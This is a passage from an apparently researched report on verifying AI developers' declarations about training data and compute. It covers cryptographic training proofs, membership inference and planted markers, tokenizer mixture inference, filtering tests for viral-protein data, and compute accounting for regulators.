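The paper describes its overhead of 2 to 10 per cent as roughly five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate. But the two figures are for different tasks, because the new design leaves most of the run unproven. Like replay, it can therefore miss false steps when there are few of them. Checking 1,000 steps will almost certainly reveal a problem if 1 per cent of the steps are false, but has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a single carefully chosen false step among 100,000.

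The design is better suited to compute thresholds, because only large-scale cheating changes the total much. Each proof can include a running count of operations and show that the count has not passed a declared limit. If the example developer declares 8 trillion tokens but trains on 9.2 trillion, about 13 per cent of the training data is missing from the published hash. In that case, 33 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding some of the missing data.

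### Measured and estimated figures

The only direct measurements behind the headline overhead are small-scale tests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are open about this and separate what they measured from what they expect:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight chips |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
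| Total overhead for the developer | About 2–10% | Estimated by applying the figures above to a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Constraints for each multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimated; could be 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per chip | Assumed; may be optimistic |
| Cost of all the proofs | About $326,000 | Calculated from the estimates above |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

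If proving were ten times slower than assumed, the proofs would cost about $3.3 million, still only 3 per cent of the training budget. The bigger risk is that the proofs might not work at all. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The proposal's first target is a model with 1 million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the protocol.

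The auditor also needs a reliable way to match the traffic on the cables to the numbers inside the model. Nvidia's communication software does not send data in a stable, documented format, so the auditor would need a modified version of that software or the company's help.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature, and says that reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof is an open and intricate problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 method for checking approximate calculations that might eventually reduce the computation their proofs require by a factor of 10 to 100. They also cite a 2026 technique that makes deterministic attention up to 1.28 times faster.

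Thirty-six months from June 2026 is mid-2029. The paper contrasts this with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips, but Petrie and Aarne estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. The time saved may therefore be small, particularly since a proof of concept would still have to be developed into a system that regulators could use.

### What the design leaves out

The proposal covers only pre-training of dense models in one data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the design could be extended to the missing cases without being replaced, but each case needs further research.

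During training, a mixture-of-experts model computes which experts will process each token, so the developer cannot specify the exact calculation in advance. The developer would have to hash these routing choices at every step and prove that they were computed correctly. Several of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use this design.

In reinforcement learning, the developer would have to prove that the model generated the answers it trained on and that those answers were scored correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with mathematics and computer code, where a fixed program can score the answers. If another model scored them, the developer would also need a record of how it trained that model.

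Training across several data centres is harder to audit in practice because the auditor needs a device on every connection, and different companies may control different parts of the network. The devices also cannot observe traffic between chips inside the same server.

For the example developer, a working version of this design would cover the main training run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP but not the 2 × 10^24 FLOP that another model used to generate the synthetic text. Including that generation compute takes the total over the European threshold.

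## Testing data declarations against the model

Replay and proof depend on the developer's records. Without those records, an outsider can still give the model text and study its responses. Ordinary customers see only the model's answers. A tester with "grey-box" access also sees the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Some companies' interfaces provide these probabilities, and anyone can compute them for a model with published weights.

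### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of the paper's datasets contained hospital discharge records, where a person's mere presence in the data is sensitive.

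The main sign that a language model was trained on a document is an unusually low loss on it. But the loss is also low on text that is easy to predict, such as a standard contract. One method, Zlib, therefore compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

Each method gives the document a score, and the tester counts a document as used if its score is above a chosen cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of used documents the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused documents it flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random used document scores higher than a random unused one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

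As with the health-data classifier, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can mislead when true cases are rare. Suppose a writers' association tests 10,000 novels, of which the developer used 100. A test with a true-positive rate of 20 per cent flags 20 of those 100, plus 99 of the 9,900 unused novels, so only 17 per cent of its flags are correct. If the developer had used 5,000 of the novels, the same test would flag 1,000 used and 50 unused novels, and 95 per cent of its flags would be correct.

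The association doesn't know which case it is in. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this uncertainty with a method that estimates how much of the data the developer used and controls the share of flagged items that are wrongly flagged.

### Flawed test sets

Early results from membership tests on language models looked good because the used and unused documents were different kinds of text. WikiMIA, a popular test set, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used and articles from after January 2023 as unused. A classifier could separate them by their words alone, since only the newer ones mention recent events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a word-counting classifier that flagged 94.7 per cent of the older articles at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent without using the model, far better than the best membership test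 on the same data.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from open models whose developers had published the training order. They picked a checkpoint partway through training and counted text from before it as used and text from after it as unused. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should not differ in any other way, and word-counting classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six membership tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

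### The strongest results on large models

Those six methods take little compute. The more powerful Likelihood Ratio Attack involves training many "reference" models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to try it at scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. With the usual single pass over the data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size they tried, up to 1 billion parameters.

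In one experiment, half of the candidate documents were in the training data. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates, 713 were in the data, compared with about 500 expected from a random selection. If the developer had used only 1 per cent of the candidates, about one in 40 of the documents above the same cut-off would have been in the training data.

An outsider would not have enough compute to use this method on the example developer's model anyway. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models per attack, and training that many copies of a 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP model would take about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

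Repetition makes documents easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. If the example developer trains on its licensed data four times, that data should be easier to detect than its web crawl.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods that need less compute on open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They matched texts used in training with unused texts by wording and, where they could, by date and quality. The best AUC was 0.68, which the simple Zlib method reached without any labelled examples. On pre-training data alone, Zlib averaged 0.59, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' result. Without the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, in either direction.

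Maths problems from purpose-built collections were the exception. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the five best methods averaged an AUC of 0.97 on the 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary maths discussions from a web forum were much harder to detect. GSM8K is also a common benchmark, so membership inference may be most useful for checking a developer's claim that it did not train on test questions.

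Fine-tuning data can also be easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the tokens a model predicts wrongly, because the model still gives text it was trained on a raised probability there. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this method detected 66.3 per cent of the items used in fine-tuning at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the previous best method. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the figure may not carry over to a large model.

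### Can such a test prove use?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better methods would not solve the problem. A newspaper that accuses a developer of training on an article must show that the model would rarely behave as it does if it had been trained without that article. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore the share of models trained without the article that the test would still flag. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the article, using a dataset and method that only the developer knows.

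Researchers instead measure how often the test flags other articles that the model cannot have seen. Zhang and colleagues object to each way of choosing them:

- Articles published after the model's training cut-off date differ in topic and style, as WikiMIA showed.
- Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have crawled the newspaper a year earlier and used neither group.
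- Unpublished drafts of the same article are usually less polished, and publishing an article changes the rest of the internet.

They illustrate the last point with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been equally likely. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

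An accused developer could also argue that the test result is a false positive. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones. The developer could demonstrate this in court by making a few near-copies and showing that the test flags them too.

These objections are convincing reasons not to treat one document's score as proof. They matter less if an inspector only uses the scores to decide which of a developer's files to ask for first.

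### Testing a whole collection

Combining weak evidence from many documents can give a strong result. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes testing an author's whole body of work, with a trusted arbiter who gets grey-box access to the model.

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 articles that the developer may have used and 10,000 similar ones that it cannot have used. If the test has an AUC of only 0.52 on single articles and its scores follow a bell curve, the two groups' average scores differ by about 0.07 standard deviations. The standard error of that difference is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. If the articles are independent, a gap five times the standard error would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

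The effect of a flaw in the comparison grows in the same way. If the first 10,000 articles were older and slightly easier to predict for that reason, the publisher could get an equally strong result from a model that had trained on none of them.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) explains when the statistics are valid. Its method splits each document into chunks and combines the evidence so that a few memorised passages still count. It then compares the document's score with the scores of documents known not to have been used in training, and produces a list of suspected training documents. An auditor can limit the expected share of false accusations on the list to, say, 10 per cent, which addresses the writers' association's problem.

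The guarantee holds only if the documents known to be unused are interchangeable with the suspect documents that were also unused. One of Niu and colleagues' case studies may not meet this condition, because it compares books published by 2021 with books from 2023. Their test on scientific papers is sounder because it uses papers that the dataset's compilers had set aside.

Partial use of a dataset is also hard to detect. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, but it does not cover developers that trained on fewer than half of the samples. A developer that filtered a collection down to its best third could therefore avoid detection by this method.

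### Planted markers

Data owners can avoid the comparison problem by marking their data before they publish it. For example, a newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in an article's web code. An auditor could later rank that number against a large random sample of other nine-digit numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the number, the number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the top 1 per cent.

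If there are N possible markers and the auditor accepts any rank up to k, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. The test does not require retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues accept it as sound evidence if the newspaper chose the marker at random and the choice did not affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string that only crawlers read should satisfy the second condition.

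A negative result is much less informative, because the developer's cleaning software may have deleted the hidden number, or the model may have trained on it once among 8 trillion tokens without learning it.

Watermarks spread the marker through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher's text uses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of that text will also use them more often. Zhang and colleagues cite work that could detect this effect when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. In the running example, 5 per cent is 400 billion tokens, as much as all the licensed data. Few publishers own that much text, though a watermark might work for a smaller fine-tuning dataset.

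*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) argues that its markers could meet the standards of a court. At a 10 per cent injection rate, the method detected use in a 7-billion-parameter model 73.4 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A positive result is therefore about 73 times as likely if the developer used the data as if it did not. That is strong evidence, but a court would still need other facts, because if the chance that the developer had used the data was 1 per cent before the test, a positive result would raise it to only about 43 per cent.

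### Verbatim extraction

An author who planted nothing in her text can try to make the model reproduce it. If a short prompt produces 50 tokens of distinctive prose word for word, coincidence is not a believable explanation. Zhang and colleagues count this as sound evidence too, if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt does not reveal it. The tester also has to switch off web search, because otherwise the product might be copying a page it has just retrieved.

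A summary of the plot is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned it from reviews.

Extraction usually fails even when the developer did use the text. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 documents that their test had correctly identified. For the easiest one, they estimated that someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of success.

Successful extraction also doesn't show whether the developer put the text in the right source class. The same chapter could have come from a licensed e-book, a pirated dataset or a fan's website.

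### What a tokenizer reveals

Some declarations are about proportions, such as how much of the data was code. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can help check these. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills, even when they keep the model closed.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It then counts again and merges the next most common pair, repeating this tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists these merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this order reveals what was in the sample.

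Suppose the sample contains only English and code. In every thousand pairs of English, "t" followed by "h" occurs 20 times and a semicolon followed by a new line never occurs. In code, the figures are 5 and 30. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common overall. Writing *a* for the share of code:

30a ≥ 20(1 − a) + 5a

This gives a ≥ 0.44, so at least 44 per cent of the sample was code. Every merge gives more inequalities like this one. Hayase and colleagues use a standard optimisation method to find the proportions that come closest to satisfying them all.

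They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The table converts their results into typical errors, in percentage points per category.

| Mixture | Typical error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 human languages | 0.015 | 12 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 | 12 |
| 5 English-language sources, such as books and web pages | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10 human languages, using comparison text from a different source | 1.7 | 12 |

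"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that the training data for OpenAI's tokenizers was 99 per cent English for GPT-2, 63 per cent code for GPT-3.5 and 39 per cent in languages other than English for GPT-4o. The GPT-2 estimate matches OpenAI's disclosure.

These figures describe the data used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, the method estimated 23 per cent books, whereas Meta reported 4.5 per cent for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Meta took the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges provide no evidence about Meta's data.

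*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the idea further by testing whether a particular dataset was used to build a tokenizer. Neither method can detect data that the developer added after fixing the tokenizer. They also can't distinguish licensed news from crawled news, because the words are the same.

### Testing a claim that a class was absent

A single good positive result can refute a claim such as "no user data", but no number of negative results can prove it.

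A regulator could open accounts with the developer's chatbot, type random markers into the conversations and test the next model for them. If the regulator initially put the probability that the developer had trained on the chats at 50 per cent, a negative result would lower it to about 21 per cent, assuming the detection rates reported for a 10 per cent injection rate. But a few planted chats would be a tiny fraction of the example developer's 300 billion tokens of user data, so the detection rate would be far lower and a negative result would barely change that probability.

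An inspector can test for hazardous training data by checking whether the model has the skills that the data would have taught it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on language models whose developers filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data. The models kept their general abilities but scored low on proxy tests of knowledge about biological threats.

A low score could also come from a model that was trained on the material but refuses to answer. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal training or unlearning, whereas the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. An inspector with the weights could therefore fine-tune the model briefly on biology. If the missing skill came back almost at once, the developer's claim to have filtered the data would look doubtful.

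That test would be unfair to developers of small biological models, according to evidence from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The two smallest filtered models had caught up with their unfiltered counterparts at predicting viral sequences by the first check, after 500 steps of fine-tuning, so an inspector would have wrongly suspected an honest developer.

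Even before fine-tuning, the effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. One test measured the correlation between the models' rankings of mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The table shows how this correlation changed when Maiwald and colleagues excluded all viral proteins from the 3-billion-parameter model's training data.

| Virus family | Change in correlation | Laboratory datasets |
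|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae (includes HIV) | −0.342 | 6 |
| Flaviviridae (includes dengue) | −0.294, but uncertain | 3 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (includes influenza) | −0.018 | 9 |
| Siphoviridae (infect bacteria) | −0.010 | 5 |
| All viral datasets | −0.124 | 31 |

An inspector who tested only influenza proteins could barely tell the filtered model from the unfiltered one. Testing retroviruses would show a clearer difference, but only because Maiwald and colleagues had a matching unfiltered model for comparison. A regulator normally has one model and does not know how well it would have performed with the missing data, and nobody knows this for Evo 2 either.

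Good performance doesn't prove that the developer lied, because models can transfer skills from permitted data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model.

A true declaration can also mislead. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the excluded viruses restored its performance for less than $80 of computing time. A developer that did this could truthfully say it had excluded viral proteins from pre-training while selling a model that had learned from them. So a declaration that data was excluded is useful only if it covers every stage of training.

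### What each test can show

| Claim | Test | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used this document | Membership inference | Token probabilities | Weak evidence of use; a similar text could explain it | Almost nothing |
| The developer used this collection | Dataset inference | Usually token probabilities, plus matching unused documents | Probable use of at least part, if the documents really match | Little; the developer may have used a small part |
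| The developer used this marked text | Random marker | Token probabilities, and a marker planted before collection | Strong evidence, with a known false-positive rate | The developer may have skipped or cleaned the text, or the model may not have learned the marker |
| The model trained on this passage | Verbatim extraction | The model's answers, with web search off | Strong evidence that it trained on some copy, but not where the copy came from | Almost nothing |
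| A given share of the data was code or a certain language | Analysis of merge rules | The tokenizer | A close estimate for the tokenizer's own data | A language or code was rare or missing in the tokenizer's data, but perhaps not in the model's |
| The developer excluded a hazardous class | Capability test | The model's answers; weights for fine-tuning | The skill is present, from excluded data or from transfer | Consistent with exclusion, but the model may have seen the data and learned little |

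## Checking that no compute was left out

Suppose the developer in the running example declares 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector replays enough of the run to be confident of that figure. The total can still be too low, because replay covers only declared work. If the developer never mentioned the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the synthetic text, perhaps months earlier and on rented chips in another country, the total would omit it. The total could also omit an earlier training run whose weights went into this model, or fine-tuning at a second data centre.

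To find work that a developer left out of its records, an inspector has to start from the chips instead. Every operation ran on some chip at some time, and a company has a limited number of chips. If the inspector can establish what nearly all of them were doing, few are left that could have done undeclared work. This method is called compute accounting.

### From chips to a remainder

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that compute is easier to account for than the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms are hard to track because they take up almost no space, and electricity is hard to track because it has too many other uses. High-end AI chips are easier because they are specialised and thousands of them fill a building.

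The accounting has four steps:

1. Register the chips, with their owners and locations.
2. Measure capacity, for example by counting the days each chip was available.
3. Match declared jobs to that capacity, and test whether the jobs really took place, for instance by replay.
4. Subtract. The remainder is the most that undeclared work could have used.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips. Over 90 days it has 9 million chip-days, and at 40 per cent utilisation the chips deliver about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Its accounts might look like this:

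| Use | Chip-days | Share | Capacity at 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 4,500,000 | 50% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Serving customers | 2,700,000 | 30% | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Research experiments | 630,000 | 7% | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 450,000 | 5% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Repairs and idle time | 270,000 | 3% | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | 450,000 | 5% | 1.5 × 10^25 |

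These accounts rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, which would need about a third of the capacity. Even at their full theoretical speed, the unexplained chips could have done only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But they could have done a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs only about 3 per cent of capacity.

That bound covers only one quarter. A company that hid 5 per cent of its capacity every quarter would reach 10^26 operations in about 19 months, so the inspector has to carry the unaccounted-for compute forward from each quarter to the next.

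The bound also depends on testing every large entry. If the inspector accepted the company's word on how much capacity it uses to serve customers, 35 per cent of the total capacity would be untested, which is enough for a training run of 1.1 × 10^26.

The accounts record what each chip did in each period, but the European rules count all the compute that contributed to a model, so even perfect accounts would not give the legal total. For example, a company could record the generation of synthetic text as ordinary customer service. The inspector would confirm that a model had generated text but would not learn that the company later trained on it. The accounts therefore also need to state which model each job contributed to, and the inspector has to compare that with the data inventory.

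### How much did a declared job need?

Chip-days are easy to count, but it is hard to know how many a job required. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the main training run in the table took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as declared. If the company hid the fact that its chips achieved 50 per cent utilisation, the run needed only 3.6 million chip-days. The other 900,000 could have supplied 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for something else.

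The inspector could solve this by assuming that the company worked efficiently. The run would then be credited with only 3.6 million chip-days, and the unexplained share would rise from 5 to 15 per cent. A dishonest company could no longer gain by overstating how long a job took, but an honest one that really achieved 40 per cent would look as if it were hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help such a company improve its software, which would also cut its costs.

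Another method is to attach power sensors to the chips and estimate the number of operations from the electricity they use. The conversion is complicated because raising a chip's clock speed increases its operations proportionally but its power use by more, and temperature and the type of calculation also affect power use. The sensors also cannot distinguish new work from repeated work. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gives the example of a declared 10^25 FLOP run for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recomputed activations. A cheating developer could give the same explanation for hidden work. But repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third to the operations, so an inspector could reasonably question an extra 50%.

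The inspector could also compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. A company might defeat this check by finishing the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues do not know how practical that would be.

These problems make 5 per cent an ambitious target. They matter less to a regulator looking for an undeclared run of 10^26 operations, because even the cautious figure of 15 per cent would allow an undeclared run of only about 5.8 × 10^25 operations at 50 per cent utilisation.

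### Registers, bills and meters

The check starts with a register of chips, but nobody has a complete one. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres. Owners would report each time they sold or moved chips, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against their identification numbers. But millions of chips were already in use without central tracking, and finding them would depend on owners' reports, sales records and tip-offs.

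For rented chips, the inspector can check the cloud provider's invoices, which usually list chip-hours. Generating the running example's synthetic text would have occupied 8,192 rented H100s for about a week at 40 per cent utilisation, or two weeks at 20 per cent. At the optimistic prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, the bill would be about $1.4 million. A regulator that asked only the provider used for the main run would miss a bill from another provider, so it should also check the developer's payments to other providers. No such invoice would exist if the developer owned the chips or bought the finished text from another company.

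Electricity meters show that chips were busy but not what they were doing. Training often uses a larger share of a chip's peak speed than answering customers does, say 40 per cent against 20. An operator could slow its training to make it look like answering customers, and in this example the training would take twice as long. Scher and Thiergart think a government might accept that delay. They suggest letting inspectors read the code once and record the chips' power use and traffic during an approved job. Later readings would have to match those records. The readings would look much the same whether the model was answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so they could not help inspectors check what kind of data a company used.

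### Limits on network links

Large training runs need fast links because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Generating text needs much less traffic between groups of chips. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups (of 128, for example) with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside.

At 40 per cent utilisation, one such group would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The inspector could rule out a large training run on those chips by checking the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this highly feasible with existing technology and think it could be ready in under a year. But researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, which would weaken the limit.

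The limit has a larger gap when it comes to the European compute total. It is designed to let each group generate text, so the groups could still produce synthetic data for a model trained elsewhere. The 2 × 10^24 FLOP missing from the running example could have come from chips that complied with the limit.

### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors can count chips, look for unmetered power cables and hidden rooms, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves equipment between visits. They can do this only at sites they know about. Satellite images may reveal a large new data centre, but they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips or ordinary computers.

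People who work for the developer or its suppliers may know about undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for GPT-4, 529 in the one for Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Gemini. A secret data centre would also need builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants. The researchers propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office controlled by the verifier, so that nobody stands out by going there. Employees could check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and report anything false.

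It would be difficult to hide a data centre from all those people. But a handful of engineers could run a week of text generation without knowing that it counted toward the legal compute total. A company could also restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Three plans for combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into finding unreported work on known chips and finding unreported chips. A regime is roughly as strong as the weaker of these two searches. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of secret runs in known data centres but only 20 per cent of those in hidden ones, a developer intent on cheating would do better to build a hidden one.

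A developer could also split the work. If it did 6 × 10^24 FLOP on spare capacity at a declared site and the same amount at a hidden site, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, though neither part would alone. The researchers suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall threshold, for example at half of it. At that limit, the company with 100,000 chips would have to account for all but about 1.6 per cent of its capacity.

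They propose six layers of evidence, each meant to cover both parts of the search as well as the accuracy of declared work. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led group including Harack and Trager proposes a narrower approach. Data centres would be fitted with special-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked would test confidential records without revealing them.

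| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Six layers, technical and human | Verification hardware and a jointly checked data centre | Chip register and inspections, followed by compute accounting |
| Available soon | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today | Register, inspections and network limits in under a year; accounting too, but with only medium feasibility |
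| Needs more work | The technical layers | Should be possible after five years of serious effort | Replay, 1–5 years; flexHEG, 2–5 years |
| Small sites | Count if one owner controls thousands of chips in total | Must be covered | May need monitoring |

The biggest disagreement is over what would work now. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume the rules may apply to military and intelligence work, where no government would give inspectors that access. Both can be right, since an inspector who is allowed to read the code needs less special hardware.

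Scher and Thiergart estimated that compute accounting would take less than a year, but they expected forthcoming work by Baker's group to solve some of its problems. That work describes three methods that look workable, though it still lists estimating efficient utilisation as an open research problem. A rough version of the accounting could start quickly, but accounts precise enough to rule out a 10^25 run would probably take longer.

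The groups also disagree about how much one country can learn without another's help. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence work as a full layer of evidence, though they are unsure how effective it would be. Harack and colleagues think it can reveal the broad shape of a country's chip and power infrastructure but little about the computations inside. Their view seems more realistic for a compute declaration. A spy might discover a data centre, but would need a source inside it or access to its systems to learn that 2 × 10^24 FLOP went into a particular model.

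Agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND and Oxford papers and Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI and Oxford papers.

All three also focus on governments that might help their own companies cheat. A regulator supervising companies in its own country has an easier task, because the cloud provider is usually a separate business with its own legal duties, and employees can report a violation without betraying their government. Invoices and staff reports should therefore be more useful to the AI Office than to a country checking a rival.

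### Estimating compute from outside

Researchers without any access use the same two formulas as developers, with whatever numbers they can find. Anyone could estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. For most closed models, neither number is public.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates for many models. Baker and colleagues use its data to describe typical large training runs. When Epoch AI lacks the numbers for either formula, it relies on indirect signs such as benchmark scores.

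Google's Gemini Ultra shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Google trained it on groups of 4,096 chips but did not say how many groups it used. Scher and Thiergart cite a public estimate of 12 to 19 groups, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips, a 1.6-fold range. The usual ranges for training time (two to six months) and utilisation (20 to 60 per cent) would each widen the range threefold, making the highest compute estimate about 14 times the lowest.

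An estimate with that much uncertainty and a central value of 5 × 10^25 would range from about 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26. The model would be above the European threshold throughout that range, but could be above or below the American one. The central value would probably also be too low as a legal total, because outsiders usually estimate the main training run and cannot see privately generated data.

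Outsiders have little more information about closed models released in 2026, because their developers do not have to publish the compute total. Unless a developer volunteers the missing numbers, any outside estimate, including Epoch's, depends heavily on assumptions.

A regulator without access can still use a company's chip count to calculate the most compute the company could have used. A company with only 8,192 H100s could not perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, even at full theoretical speed, unless it had rented others. For a company with 100,000 chips, this limit is too high to be informative. The company could have trained a model above the American threshold or spent the whole quarter serving customers. To find out which, the regulator would need the company's job records and some independent way to check them.

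## What regulators can rest on a declaration

Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. How much this matters depends on what a government does with the figures. An official may waste a month by using a wrong figure to choose which model to test next, but a government could lose far more if it holds back its own AI programme because of a rival's wrong figure.

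### Choosing which models to examine

A false declaration does the least harm here. Suppose the developer in the running example leaves out its synthetic data and reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.16 × 10^25. The AI Office would overlook a model trained with far less compute than the largest runs of 2025.

To hide a leading model, a developer would have to understate its training compute by a much larger factor. Reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 understates the total by a factor of about 17. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between the results of the hardware and architecture formulas as evidence of non-compliance.

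A careful liar would falsify both estimates. The regulator could still test the model, because benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues propose such spot checks for models that supposedly fall well below the threshold. If a model matches the leading models with a declared seventeenth of their compute, it might just be efficient, but the regulator would have good reason to ask for its technical file.

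Self-reporting with a few checks like these seems enough to draw up a list of models to examine. Critics object that compute is the wrong criterion for choosing them.

### The case against compute thresholds

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that compute measures only one input to training. Better data and methods can make a model more capable without raising its compute. Distillation can give a model powerful skills with a fraction of the usual compute, and new designs also reduce the compute needed. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as transformers after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. If that reduction held for much larger models, a developer could replace a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP with an equally good one that took about 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

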